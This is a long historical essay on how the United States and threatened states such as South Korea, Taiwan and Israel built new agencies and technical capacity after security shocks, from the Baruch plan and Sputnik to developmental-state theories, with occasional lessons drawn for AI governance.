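While Congress debated domestic control, the Truman administration was trying to put atomic energy under international control. A committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who later became the commission's first chairman, produced a plan in March 1946. Its members doubted that inspectors could catch a government secretly diverting material from its own enrichment plants, so they proposed that an international authority own or manage uranium mines and all dangerous plants. Individual countries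 would be left only safer work, such as research with small quantities of material. If a government then seized a plant, other countries would know at once and have time to react.

Truman and his secretary of state, James Byrnes, did not much like the report, according to Restricted Data, but it leaked, and people took it for official policy. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version to the United Nations on 14 June. Baruch added automatic punishment for violators that no country could veto, and under his plan the United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban and destroy atomic weapons first and work out inspection later. On 1 July the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed Baruch's plan that December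 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it went no further.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, describes two explanations of why the plan failed. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the failure to growing Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Many historians also stress that Joseph Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945 and did not intend to stop it.

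A more equal offer might have succeeded if the terms were the problem, but if Stalin was determined to have a bomb, no offer would have worked while he lacked one. The early start of the Soviet programme makes Stalin's determination the more plausible explanation, but the United States never made a more equal offer, so nobody can be sure. American politics would have made such an offer difficult anyway. The new Atomic Energy Act provided that any later treaty would override it, but the senators who would have had to approve that treaty had just spent months strengthening secrecy.

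AI researchers mostly use the plan as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not see an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limited the spread of nuclear weapons, came only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Some researchers also cite the plan as a precedent for ambitious proposals. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the shock of the bomb made governments seriously consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive, and Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Acheson-Lilienthal proposal to argue for similarly ambitious thinking about AI.

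Few of these works propose copying nuclear institutions directly. Hatz reports that researchers repeatedly note that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that there is no agreement about AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz concludes that the comparison can still be useful because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is informative. But Hatz was likely to find some use for the analogy, since the review included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. It left out critics who rejected the comparison without studying a nuclear case.

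Control of physical inputs is the most practical idea to borrow from nuclear governance. Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that nuclear-style international control might suit AI that could do very broad harm, takes great resources to build, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, and several works in Hatz's review compare them to fissile material. The history of the 1940s gives some support for controlling materials rather than ideas. Soviet spies obtained detailed information about the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed four years after Hiroshima to get the uranium, build the plants and test a weapon. The comparison is weaker once an AI system exists, because a thief who copies a trained model does not have to rebuild the data center that trained it.

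## Agencies created after Korea and Sputnik, 1950 to 1969

The Korean War led the United States to create two organisations that drew little public notice, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Epidemic Intelligence Service. In 1957 the Soviet satellite Sputnik caused much more alarm, and within a year the country had a defence research agency, a space agency and a new law on education. Some of the danger that prompted these changes turned out to be imaginary, and several of the people who pushed for the changes had already wanted much the same thing for other reasons.

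### Codebreaking and the Korean War

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy broke enemy codes separately, with great success. Officials proposed a single intelligence agency as early as 1943, but both services resisted a merger (Burns 1990, *The Origins of the National Security Agency 1940-1952*). In 1949 the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, forced their main codebreaking centres into one Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA). The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the armed services, then amended its charter to give a council of military officers control of it.

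When North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA) had no Korean linguists, no Korean dictionaries and nobody working on North Korean messages. Other departments had hardly asked for such work. North Korea's relations with its neighbours ranked fifteenth out of sixteen on a list of secondary priorities. Within two weeks AFSA raised the number of listening positions covering North Korea from two to twelve, and the war soon brought it more money and staff. But it could not stop the Army and the Air Force from duplicating each other's work on Soviet and Chinese communications, and the duplication continued until March 1952.

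Troops at the front got better support. Small teams listened to enemy voice radio and warned nearby units of attacks, and by June 1952 ten of these teams were working along the Eighth Army's front. David Hatch, in a history for the NSA, thinks senior commanders judged AFSA too harshly because they remembered the high-level German and Japanese messages they had read in World War II.

The State Department and the CIA complained that a military agency neglected the diplomatic and economic information they needed. In December 1951 Walter Bedell Smith, the CIA's director, proposed a review, and President Harry Truman ordered one three days later. George Brownell, a New York lawyer, led it. His committee worked at the CIA, drew its staff from the CIA and the State Department, and had no serving military officers as members. The Joint Chiefs protested in February 1952, too late to affect the review.

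Brownell's committee estimated that the United States had 32,500 people working in communications intelligence and spent about $400 million a year on it. AFSA, supposedly the central authority, had 7,600 of those people and $35 million. Truman accepted most of the committee's recommendations, and on 4 November 1952 the NSA replaced AFSA, taking over its staff, funds and buildings.

The NSA differed from its predecessor mainly in its authority. Its director could give instructions to the services' listening stations and answered to the secretary of defence instead of the Joint Chiefs. The State Department and the CIA each received two votes on the board that set policy, which now decided by majority instead of unanimously. General Ralph Canine, who became the NSA's first director, had welcomed the plan in *Memorandum From the Director of the Armed Forces Security Agency* because it would finally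 make the director's authority "commensurate with his responsibilities". The services still controlled intelligence that directly supported troops in the field.

The dispute over who should run codebreaking predated the Korean War, and the civilian departments used wartime failures to win it. The Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA) already had expert staff, and the war had eased its shortage of money, so it mainly lacked legal authority. The coalition in charge became broader but remained secret and entirely within the executive branch.

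### Disease detectives

The Communicable Disease Center (CDC), now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, grew out of a wartime programme against malaria around southern military bases. Alexander Langmuir became its chief epidemiologist in 1949 and wanted a staff of field investigators who could help any state with an outbreak. A year of intensive recruiting produced only two young doctors, neither trained for the work. The National Institutes of Health also claimed the job of investigating epidemics, but its officials said they would answer only the "interesting" requests from states, as Langmuir recalls in *The Epidemic Intelligence Service of the Center for Disease Control*.

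Langmuir, who had served on a secret military committee on biological warfare since 1947, argued that the country already had too few epidemiologists for ordinary needs and would need many more if a biological attack were even slightly probable. The argument worked because both jobs required the same people. A germ attack would probably first appear as an unexplained cluster of illness, and a doctor who had traced natural outbreaks would know how to investigate it. Staff hired to protect against an attack could therefore work on natural outbreaks every week.

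After the CDC got its training programme approved, the prospect of being drafted for the Korean War brought in recruits. A military draft of doctors was due to take effect in July 1951, and in one week of September 1950 Langmuir received a series of applications from doctors who preferred to serve at the CDC. The first class of the Epidemic Intelligence Service, 22 physicians and one sanitary engineer, reported for duty in July 1951.

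*Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, credits fear of biological warfare with helping the young CDC win money and powers. Langmuir notes, however, that the service's funds all came from programmes against particular diseases, and that nobody ever earmarked money for training. The security argument won permission for the service and, together with the draft, filled its posts. Programmes against polio and other ordinary diseases then paid most of the running costs.

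No biological attack came, and the officers worked on other public health problems. In 1955 they led the investigation that traced 260 polio cases to unsafe vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California, according to the CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service*. They set up national surveillance for polio, and the CDC copied the system for influenza in 1957. More than 100 of them later helped eradicate smallpox. *Bright, Aggressive, and Abrasive* (Kelsey 2006) counts 20 other countries that set up similar training programmes. The Cutter case shows that a programme created out of fear of foreign weapons could also strengthen the government's capacity to control a dangerous domestic product.

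Historians have been more critical than Langmuir. Fee and Brown (2001), in *Preemptive biopreparedness*, conclude that the United States had no real cause to fear a Communist biological attack. They also argue that the campaign narrowed public health work, contributed to the Cold War climate and brought no sustained benefit to health programmes across the country. Langmuir's own figures partly support the last point. Of the 979 officers who had finished their two years when he counted them, only 61 were working for state or local health departments, while 296 were in private practice or business. But these figures leave out the help that officers on active duty gave states during outbreaks.

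The government also funded weapons because of the same fear. In a later memorandum, *Early publications on BW theory*, Langmuir recalled that the 1947 committee had recommended a major expansion of biological warfare research, "both offensive and defensive", and that its report became a basis for that expansion. The civil defence programme for which he wrote public guidance withered away, but the disease detectives lasted much better, probably because state health officials had a use for them in peacetime.

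### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It weighed 184 pounds and did little except transmit a radio signal. Officials worried more about the rocket, because one that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The Soviet government had announced a successful test of such a missile in August, but many Americans had dismissed the claim as propaganda. A second satellite, launched in November, weighed 1,120 pounds and carried a dog.

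President Dwight Eisenhower insisted that Sputnik had not changed the country's security "one iota". He had evidence he could not discuss in public. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing Soviet territory since July 1956, and their pictures had helped show that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range bombers than the US Air Force had feared. The United States was also developing its own intercontinental missiles. Richard J. Barber Associates, in a history written for ARPA, the research agency founded after Sputnik, points out that secrecy about this work made Soviet successes look larger than they were.

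On 7 November the Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts, gave Eisenhower a far darker assessment. He had asked for advice on civil defence, but the panel widened its subject. It warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground, and it called for tens of billions of dollars for missiles, bomber protection and fallout shelters. Eisenhower accepted some of the military proposals and rejected the shelter programme. Newspapers soon obtained the panel's main conclusions, which seemed to confirm that the president was complacent.

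Intelligence estimates added to the alarm. In 1958 analysts judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Democrats, including John F. Kennedy in his 1960 presidential campaign, accused Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap". In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much more of the Soviet Union, analysts estimated that it had only 10 to 25 launchers, which meant the United States was ahead.

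The analysts had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build, but Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy very few of their first missiles, which were huge and slow to prepare for launch. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the overestimate by boasting about mass production. Eisenhower's doubts proved right, but he could not have been certain in 1957, because U-2 flights were infrequent and covered only part of the country, so they could not rule out missiles elsewhere.

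Research and development spending rose sharply even though the alarm was false. According to ARPA's history, combined spending by the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA rose from under $5 billion a year in 1959 to more than $13 billion in 1964, whereas the trend of the late 1950s would have taken it to about $6 billion. That is good evidence that growth accelerated. Sputnik cannot account for all of the increase, because Kennedy's 1961 decision to send astronauts to the Moon followed a new shock, the Soviet Union's launch of the first human into space. Spending did not fall back when the missile gap disappeared, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos.

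### Two agencies and a law

The first successful American response to Sputnik came from an existing team. On 31 January 1958, an Army group under the German-born engineer Wernher von Braun helped put the satellite Explorer 1 into orbit with a modified missile. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began work a week later.

Each armed service had set up its own fast-track missile office between 1954 and 1956, and scientists had spent years pressing the Defense Department to reorganise its research. Neil McElroy, who became defence secretary five days after Sputnik, wanted to end the services' uncontrolled competition over space and missile defence. The services and the Joint Chiefs opposed creating a new agency, ARPA, in his office. The urgency after Sputnik allowed McElroy to overrule them, but only with a promise that ARPA would remain small, use the services' own contracting staff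 and build no laboratories. Much of ARPA's early spending came from money that the services had already budgeted.

A separate civilian space agency had much less support before Sputnik. Eisenhower already preferred to present space as a peaceful field. In 1955 the government had promised a scientific satellite, and a Navy team was building it when Sputnik flew. After the launch, Congress wanted a visible national programme, and Eisenhower did not want the military to run all of it. The resulting law created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), which opened on 1 October 1958.

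Rosholt's administrative history describes how officials assembled NASA from existing agencies while also starting large new programmes. NASA absorbed NACA, the aeronautics committee founded in 1915, along with the Navy's satellite team and later von Braun's group. At the end of 1960, the former NACA laboratories had 49% of NASA's employees, and the centre formed from von Braun's group had another 33%. The Army was reluctant to give up von Braun's group, and the Air Force had hoped to lead in space itself. The U.S. Air Force's *An Air Force History* recounts how the service lost ground first to ARPA and then to NASA.

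The education law was the least new of the three. The Senate had passed bills for federal aid to education in three successive Congresses, and the House had let them all die, according to an account reproduced by STS Infrastructures. Representative Carl Elliott of Alabama wanted scholarships for students who could not afford college. His bills had stalled while southern politicians fought school integration, according to WBHM's *How an Alabama Congressman Got the Government to Help Pay for College*. Others opposed any federal role in education.

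After Sputnik, Stewart McClure, the clerk of the Senate committee responsible for education, suggested that an education bill might pass if its sponsors called it a defence bill. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, Representative Carl Elliott and the committee's chairman, Lister Hill, named it the National Defense Education Act. Eisenhower signed it on 2 September 1958, eleven months after the launch. The act funded student loans, graduate fellowships, and better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. It left out the undergraduate scholarships Elliott had wanted because the House preferred loans.

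In *Origins of Federal Control Over Education*, Twight (1994), an economist who opposed federal control of schools, calls the crisis behind the law a "sham". Twight quotes one congressman who later called the link to defence a "gimmick". Several witnesses who spoke of an emergency also admitted under questioning that the United States was ahead. The physicist Edward Teller, for example, told Congress that America still led in most scientific fields.

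Twight's evidence shows that the sponsors used defence as a sales argument, but not that everyone who made the argument was insincere. A country can be ahead and still have reason to fear that a rival is catching up. The federal education commissioner testified that there was no grave danger then but that there might be in ten or fifteen years, which is about how long it takes to educate a schoolchild to become an engineer.

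### From rockets to computer networks

ARPA began with $520 million and authority over every American space programme. Within two years it had lost nearly all of those programmes to NASA and the armed services, and by fiscal year 1961 its budget had fallen to around $200 million. Accounts differ on whether anyone expected this. In *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery*, Van Atta reports that Herbert York, ARPA's first chief scientist, recalled that people there understood the space role to be temporary. ARPA's own history calls the transfers unexpected and reports that the agency's first director, Roy Johnson, left disillusioned. York had by then been promoted to a post above ARPA, so he had less reason to remember the transfers as a defeat. The early work still proved useful. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* describes how ARPA had paid for a rocket design that led to the Saturn V, which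 carried astronauts to the Moon.

ARPA survived by taking on problems that no single military service was responsible for. Missile defence usually took 40% to 50% of its budget in the early and mid-1960s. ARPA was founded to keep the United States ahead in weapons, but it also built some of the capacity to control them. Another large programme, VELA, developed satellites and seismic sensors that could detect nuclear explosions. The United States could use these to check whether other countries were obeying the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. ARPA also ran research on fighting guerrillas in Vietnam and Thailand, but eventually abandoned it after growing criticism.

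ARPA's computing work started with the military problem of command and control, which is how commanders gather information and direct their forces. In 1962 the agency hired the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider to run research on it. At the time, most computer users handed in a stack of punched cards and waited hours for the result, which was too slow for a commander in a crisis. Licklider wanted people to work with the machine directly, asking a question, seeing the answer and asking another. He had set out this idea in a 1960 article, "Man-Computer Symbiosis".

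Computers were too expensive for each user to have one, so ARPA supported time-sharing, in which a machine switches among many users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. ARPA's researchers soon had powerful computers at several universities and companies, but a program or file on one machine was hard to use from another. ARPA therefore paid for a network, the ARPANET, which broke messages into packets, sent them separately over shared lines and reassembled them at the other end. The ARPANET connected its first four sites in late 1969, and the internet later grew out of it.

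York thought that losing the rockets made this possible. He told Van Atta that ARPA's other achievements would never have happened if it had remained "completely tied up with all these space programs". The limits that the services imposed in 1958 may also have helped, because ARPA had no laboratories of its own to keep busy and could drop a subject and hire different researchers elsewhere. But computing took a modest share of its money, and nobody in 1958 could have justified the agency by promising the internet. The ARPANET is a good reason to value flexible research agencies, but it is weak evidence of what a government will get from the next one.

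### Did Sputnik cause the reforms?

How far Sputnik caused these reforms depends on whether one means their content or their timing. It had little to do with the content of the education act, which closely fits John Kingdon's idea of a policy window. It had more influence on ARPA, because reformers had a long-standing complaint but had not agreed on a design for an agency. The case for Sputnik as a cause is strongest for NASA. The laboratories and engineers already existed, but it is hard to find a serious plan from before October 1957 to combine them into a civilian agency.

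Sputnik affected the timing in all three cases. Three attempts to pass an education bill had already failed in Congress, and another would probably have failed in a quiet year. The services had kept control of their own research through most of the 1950s, despite repeated warnings from scientists that Soviet technology was catching up. Those warnings reached officials in secret reports, whereas anyone with a radio could follow the satellite. A later Soviet success might have had the same effect, so Sputnik may have brought some of these changes forward by only a year or two.

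Despite the alarm, disputes over desegregation stalled proposals for broader federal aid to schools from 1959 to 1964, as Twight describes. Congress passed them in 1965, after the Civil Rights Act had settled whether segregated schools could receive federal money and the Democrats had won large majorities. Sponsors presented the 1965 law as part of a war on poverty.

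## Threatened states in East Asia, Israel and Ukraine, 1949 to 2026

South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had more reason to fear for their survival than the United States did when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and they had far less money. China's Nationalist government fled to Taiwan in 1949 after losing a civil war to the Communists, who meant to take the island as well. North Korea invaded the South in 1950. Singapore became independent in 1965, while its much larger neighbour Indonesia was still waging an undeclared war against Malaysia, the federation Singapore had just left. All three went on to build unusually capable bureaucracies. Scholars disagree about whether their rulers managed this because they had to please many people or only a few.

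### Systemic vulnerability

*Systemic Vulnerability and the Origins of Developmental States* (Doner, Ritchie and Slater, 2005) argues that rulers built developmental states because they had no easier way to stay in power. The paper defines a developmental state as one whose skilled officials work closely with business to make the whole economy more productive. These officials follow explicit rules and deal with associations that represent entire industries, instead of trading favours with individual businessmen.

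The argument starts with unrest at home. A ruler who faces angry peasants, striking workers or rival elites has to win more people over with benefits such as land or schools, which political scientists call side payments. A serious foreign threat adds to the expense, because the army needs money as well. A ruler with oil or another valuable export could pay for both. A ruler without one has to raise the money by making the economy more productive. That takes officials who can plan, exchange information with firms, check whether subsidised firms perform, and make promises that investors believe. The combination of foreign threat, popular unrest and scarce resources is called systemic vulnerability.

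After the Second World War, the governments of South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore feared both attack and popular discontent, and none had a major export commodity whose revenue could buy off that discontent. They began with rural development, education and local production of goods they had been importing. Next they promoted exports that needed a lot of cheap labour. Finally they moved into more sophisticated products, which was the most politically delicate step. Exporters under pressure from cheaper competitors could have cut wages, but rulers feared the backlash and pushed for higher productivity instead. According to Doner, Ritchie and Slater, these states' institutions matured at this stage.

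Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines are the comparison cases. Their governments seldom ran short of revenue and, according to the theory, faced no comparable foreign threat. Elites could therefore stay in power with institutions that did little more than protect property and keep prices stable.

The seven countries fit the theory well, but they can't show that all three conditions are necessary. Three conditions can be present or absent in eight combinations, and the comparison is mostly between countries with all three and countries that lacked at least two. A country with a severe threat, a restless population and plenty of oil would be a much stronger test. The claim about foreign danger is also debatable. Indonesia fought an undeclared war against Malaysia from 1963 to 1966, and Vietnamese troops reached Thailand's border in 1979. These dangers were milder than a North Korean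 invasion, but deciding that they were mild enough is a judgment, and those who made it already knew which countries had grown fastest.

### The case for narrow coalitions

*State Building and Late Development* (Waldner 2018, first published in 1999) explains East Asian success by comparing South Korea and Taiwan with Turkey and Syria. As Oh and Varcin summarise it in *The Mafioso State*, the central step in the argument is that Korean and Taiwanese elites had few serious conflicts with one another, so they could form the narrow coalitions that made the developmental state possible.

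In Turkey and Syria, by contrast, reforms threatened the wealth and position of powerful groups, and elites fought over the reforms. The winning faction had recruited workers and peasants as allies and then had to keep paying them. Waldner calls the result "precocious Keynesianism", because the state took on expensive commitments to support these groups' incomes while industry was still young. Turkey and Syria moved labour and capital from farming into factories, as South Korea and Taiwan did, but high wages and political obligations made it harder for them to match the East Asian states in raising factory productivity.

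The sociologist Erik Olin Wright taught the book and raised several doubts about it in comments collected in the University of Wisconsin's *Interrogations #9, Sociology 924, Session on Waldner* (2002). Officials who are free from costly obligations can follow a long-term plan, but they still have to work out what the plan should be. Wright guessed that they did so by trial and error. Repression could not be the full explanation either, because higher productivity depends on workers' cooperation. Japan in the 1950s obtained that cooperation through compromises within companies, after the defeat of the national labour movement.

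Wright's students thought that Waldner had neglected foreign help. The United States gave South Korea and Taiwan money and protection, and Japan later supplied technology. Wright agreed that this help mattered but pointed to the Philippines, which was also important to American strategy and never developed a comparable state. Wright also thought that South Korea did not have the right arrangement until after 1965, more than a decade after the Korean War ended. That delay is hard to explain if danger alone produces capable states.

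### Facts, timing and the meaning of coalition

The two accounts disagree partly about facts. Waldner's argument requires fairly united elites in South Korea and Taiwan, but according to an agenda for the University of Wisconsin seminar, both countries had a lot of elite conflict and rulers repressed rival factions. A student uprising brought down South Korea's first president in 1960, and a coup removed the next government a year later. One of Wright's students partly defended Waldner, arguing that the old landowning class was almost gone or politically weak in both countries, so the remaining quarrels were among people close to the state, who had too little at stake to seek mass support.

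Timing explains more of the disagreement. Waldner argues that South Korea and Taiwan built their institutions before workers and peasants gained a place in politics, while Turkey and Syria did both at the same time. Doner, Ritchie and Slater study what rulers did under existing popular pressure. Lavers (2023), in *Structural Transformation, Late-Late Development and Political Order*, distinguishes building a capable state from deciding to use it for development. Japan's colonial government had left Korea and Taiwan with centralised administrations and competent officials, but a later ruling group still needed a reason to direct them toward growth. In some countries such capacity goes unused for a long time. The political scientist Tuong Vu, who compared South Korea with Indonesia, considers colonial rule less important than how local elites dealt with each other and with the masses after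 independence.

Lavers combines the rival theories, arguing that united elites can invest in officials and infrastructure because they don't have to spend everything on buying off opponents, and that mass discontent combined with scarcity gives them a motive to do so. On this reading, Waldner explains who was able to build a developmental state, and Doner, Ritchie and Slater explain why they did.

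The word "coalition" causes much of the remaining confusion. The table separates the people who shared power from the benefits that everyone else received.

| Country | Who shared power | What popular groups received | Economic result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea and Taiwan | Officials, the military or ruling party, and private business | Land, schooling and later jobs in export industries, with little freedom to organise | Fast growth and steadily more advanced products |
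| Turkey and Syria | A winning elite faction with popular groups as allies | Side payments that raised wages and other costs | Industry grew but productivity lagged |
| North Korea | The ruling family, party and military | Food and goods through a state rationing system | Early growth, then a long decline and famine |

South Korea's coalition was fairly broad if it includes everyone the ruler had to satisfy, but narrow if it includes only people who had some say in decisions. Farmers received land and their children went to school, but the government did not consult them about industrial policy.

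The remaining disagreement is over whether side payments to popular groups help or harm the state. The answer may depend on the form of payment. Schooling makes a worker more productive, whereas a guaranteed wage costs the employer the same however much the worker produces. A study that classified side payments in a few dozen countries by whether they raise productivity would do more to settle the disagreement than further debate over whether South Korea's coalition was broad.

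### Counting supporters

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), defines coalition size more strictly. The selectorate is everyone with a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs.

Suppose that one unit of money spent on a public good, such as a road, is worth g to every citizen. If the ruler divides the unit among W essential supporters instead, each gets 1/W. Private rewards are the better way to please them when

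1/W > g

If g is 0.001, the turning point is 1,000 supporters. Private rewards are worth five times as much to each supporter as public goods when a ruler has 200 supporters, but only a hundredth as much when the ruler has 100,000. The size of the selectorate also affects loyalty, because a supporter who deserts to a challenger may not get a place in the next winning coalition. If the challenger needs 200 people from a selectorate of 10,000, the chance of a place is only 2%, so supporters stay loyal even to a ruler who gives them little.

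The theory therefore predicts poor public services and slow growth under small winning coalitions. Hanson and Gallagher tested this on Taiwan, the two Koreas, China before and after 1978, and Vietnam after its reforms of 1986. Nearly all of these governments had small coalitions, yet some produced extraordinary growth and others produced famine. China and Vietnam changed policy even though the number of people who chose their leaders changed little. Vietnamese reformers split up provinces so that more reform-minded officials would sit on the party's Central Committee.

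Hanson and Gallagher conclude that a coalition's membership matters more than its size. South Korea's and Taiwan's rulers had to take private business seriously, and less political bureaucrats often spoke up for it. North Korea's ruling group was more uniform, and the officials in charge of economic reform also ran the central plan. Hanson and Gallagher also doubt the theory's assumption that rulers who provide schools and welfare must grant political rights too. Chinese state enterprises laid off more than 30 million people between 1997 and 2001. The government expanded income support and often paid protesters what their employers owed them, but it jailed labour leaders.

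This also usefully corrects the idea of systemic vulnerability. Hanson and Gallagher accept that insecurity and scarcity drove all of these governments to industrialise. But North Korea and Mao's China were vulnerable too, so vulnerability explains the motive better than the result. Their own explanation also has weaknesses. They judged how diverse each elite was when they already knew how its economy had performed, and they assumed that the coalitions were similar in size instead of measuring them.

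North Korea also shows that a weapons programme is weak evidence of how well the rest of a state works. Its economy kept pace with the South's for decades and began to decline in the late 1970s, yet the country tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 and an intercontinental missile in 2017. A threatened government kept in power by a tiny coalition could evidently concentrate enough money and skill to build these weapons while failing to feed its population. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in 2009, so no outsider can check how safely it handles the technology.

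South Korea and Taiwan each began a secret nuclear weapons programme, and the United States, on which both depended for their defence, pressured them into stopping. The restraint came from this ally rather than from the able bureaucracies that the scholars admire.

### Creative insecurity

Mark Zachary Taylor's theory of creative insecurity is about invention and does not specify the exact form of the coalition. Taylor argues that a government will overrule the opponents of new technology when it fears foreign threats more than trouble at home. Innovation helps such a government make its own weapons, or earn the foreign currency to buy weapons, fuel and food.

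Taylor came to this view after finding that domestic institutions explained surprisingly little. *National Innovation Rates* (Taylor 2007) reviews two decades of country studies that had identified 20 to 30 important policies and institutions but no general rule. Military procurement, strong antitrust enforcement, small firms and universities seemed to explain American success, but none of them featured much in accounts of Japan's. Taylor's *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?* lists 20 strong, long-lasting democracies that did not become top innovators, including rich ones such as Australia, Norway and Italy. This suggests that broad coalitions may not be enough.

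To test the theory, Taylor scored 34 economies from 1, for mostly domestic tensions, to 5, for mostly external threats. Long histories of foreign conflict and heavy dependence on imported food and energy raised the score, while civil wars, strikes and economic inequality lowered it. The most important cases for the theory to explain are Israel, Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore, which innovated much faster after the 1970s. A simpler comparison rated countries by their most serious military disputes, from none to war, and found that those facing more threat tended to innovate more between 1975 and 1995. The correlations were modest, with none above 0.35, a level that accounts for about 12% of the variation between countries.

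Another problem with Taylor's threat score is that it includes measures, such as inequality and strikes, that could affect innovation even without a foreign enemy. A country with little inequality and few strikes may simply be well run, so some of the result could come from good government rather than fear.

Brummer (2022), in *Innovation and Threats*, separates the external danger from the domestic tensions. The main outcome is each country's patents per person, with more weight for patents that later inventors cited more often. The measure of threat is

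Tᵢ = sum of Cⱼ over all relevant states j with Sᵢⱼ < 0.775

where C is a state's share of world military, economic and demographic power, and S measures how similar two countries' foreign policies are. "Relevant" states are roughly a country's neighbours and the great powers. A country surrounded by powerful states with different foreign policies therefore has a high score, even if nobody is threatening it at the time.

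Brummer's doctoral thesis, *International Relations and National Innovation* (2020), used counts of international crises and military disputes, with data up to 2008. It found that threat increased innovation in general and military innovation in particular, a result that held across several periods and specifications. Alliances were associated with more innovation overall but not with more military innovation. The thesis also concluded that threats, alliances and innovation all influence one another. For example, a country that invents a lot may alarm its neighbours, and a country with dangerous neighbours may attract a rich protector. South Korea, Taiwan and Israel all had dangerous neighbours and American support, so it is hard to attribute their success to threat alone.

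The cut-off of 0.775 is also rather generous. It is the median for all relevant pairs of countries, so about half of them count as unfriendly. Brummer also acknowledges that the argument is about how leaders perceive threats, while the data record only leaders' surroundings.

*Technological Change and the International System*, by Milner and Solstad, examines the adoption of technology, which matters more than invention for most countries. In 1995 the seven largest industrial economies did about 84% of the world's research and development, and nearly all other countries relied on their results. Milner and Solstad collected more than 90,000 observations of 20 technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted technology faster when power was spread among several states than when a few dominated. They argue,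 much as Taylor does, that competition between states makes it riskier for a government to protect old industries.

This is the largest of the tests, but its key variable changes for the whole world at once. The world has seen only one sequence of rising and falling great powers since 1820, and trade, transport costs and much else changed at the same time. Milner and Solstad also set out to explain global waves, so their result cannot show that a particular country gained from having a hostile neighbour.

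Evidence from within the United States points the other way. *Crowding-out Innovation* (Atanassov and Nanda, 2026) followed 20,245 publicly traded companies from 1950 to 2014 and used news reports to identify unexpected changes in defence spending, especially those after the Korean War, the escalation in Vietnam, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the attacks of September 2001. An increase of one standard deviation was followed three years later by 3.92% fewer patents per company and 2.26% fewer citations per patent, but patenting rose in industries related to the military.

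Atanassov and Nanda think government borrowing was responsible. The Treasury borrowed more after each shock, mostly for short periods, and competed with companies for the same lenders. Firms with a lot of short-term debt cut back most, and those with good credit ratings suffered less. Atanassov and Nanda are cautious about calling the effect causal, and they have only four large shocks to study. Their sample also begins after the Second World War and leaves out government laboratories and universities, so their findings do not contradict the gains Gross and Sampat found around OSRD's contractors.

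ASIS International's *How Geopolitical Risk Derails Innovation* reports a similar result from a study that used a US Federal Reserve index of geopolitical risk. A 1% rise in the index was associated with 0.18% fewer patent filings per company the following year, and companies retreated from new, fast-moving technologies. Threats had a larger effect than actual hostilities.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Taylor and Brummer compare countries, while the American studies follow companies through good and bad years. A government that feels threatened for decades may train more engineers and remove barriers to new technology, even if each new scare makes private investors nervous. The American results also suggest that a sudden scare shifts invention toward military work and may not increase the total. A government that wants a particular weapon could still consider that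 shift a success.

None of these studies measures the capacity to control a technology, so a country could do very well on every measure in this literature without having a competent safety regulator. Patents record inventions, not regulatory decisions such as an inspector's order to shut down an unsafe plant. They are also a poor guide to the most dangerous inventions, since governments keep many of those secret.

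### Israel and Syria after 1973

Israel and Syria are useful to compare because they fought each other in the same war. Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with an attack on 6 October 1973. Soviet-made missiles destroyed many more Israeli tanks and aircraft than commanders had expected. Afterwards, two physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Felix Dothan and Shaul Yatziv, proposed that the army select a few exceptionally gifted recruits and train them to invent weapons. Senior officers showed little interest until Rafael Eitan became chief of staff in 1978. The programme, called Talpiot, took its first class in 1979.

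Recruits spend a little over three years on a degree in physics, mathematics and computing, and train with each branch of the forces. This teaches them what a tank crew or a pilot needs, which the civilian inventors of 1915 had little chance to learn. They then serve about six more years, mostly in military research. The programme now takes about 50 people a year.

Talpiot came from a coalition of just two professors and one determined general. It was also slow, as its first class began in the year that Israel signed a peace treaty with Egypt, and its first graduates were ready about nine years after the war that inspired it. Israel could tolerate the delay because it already had a weapons research organisation, dating from 1948, had enlarged its arms industry after France stopped supplying Israel with weapons in 1967, and could buy American weapons in the meantime.

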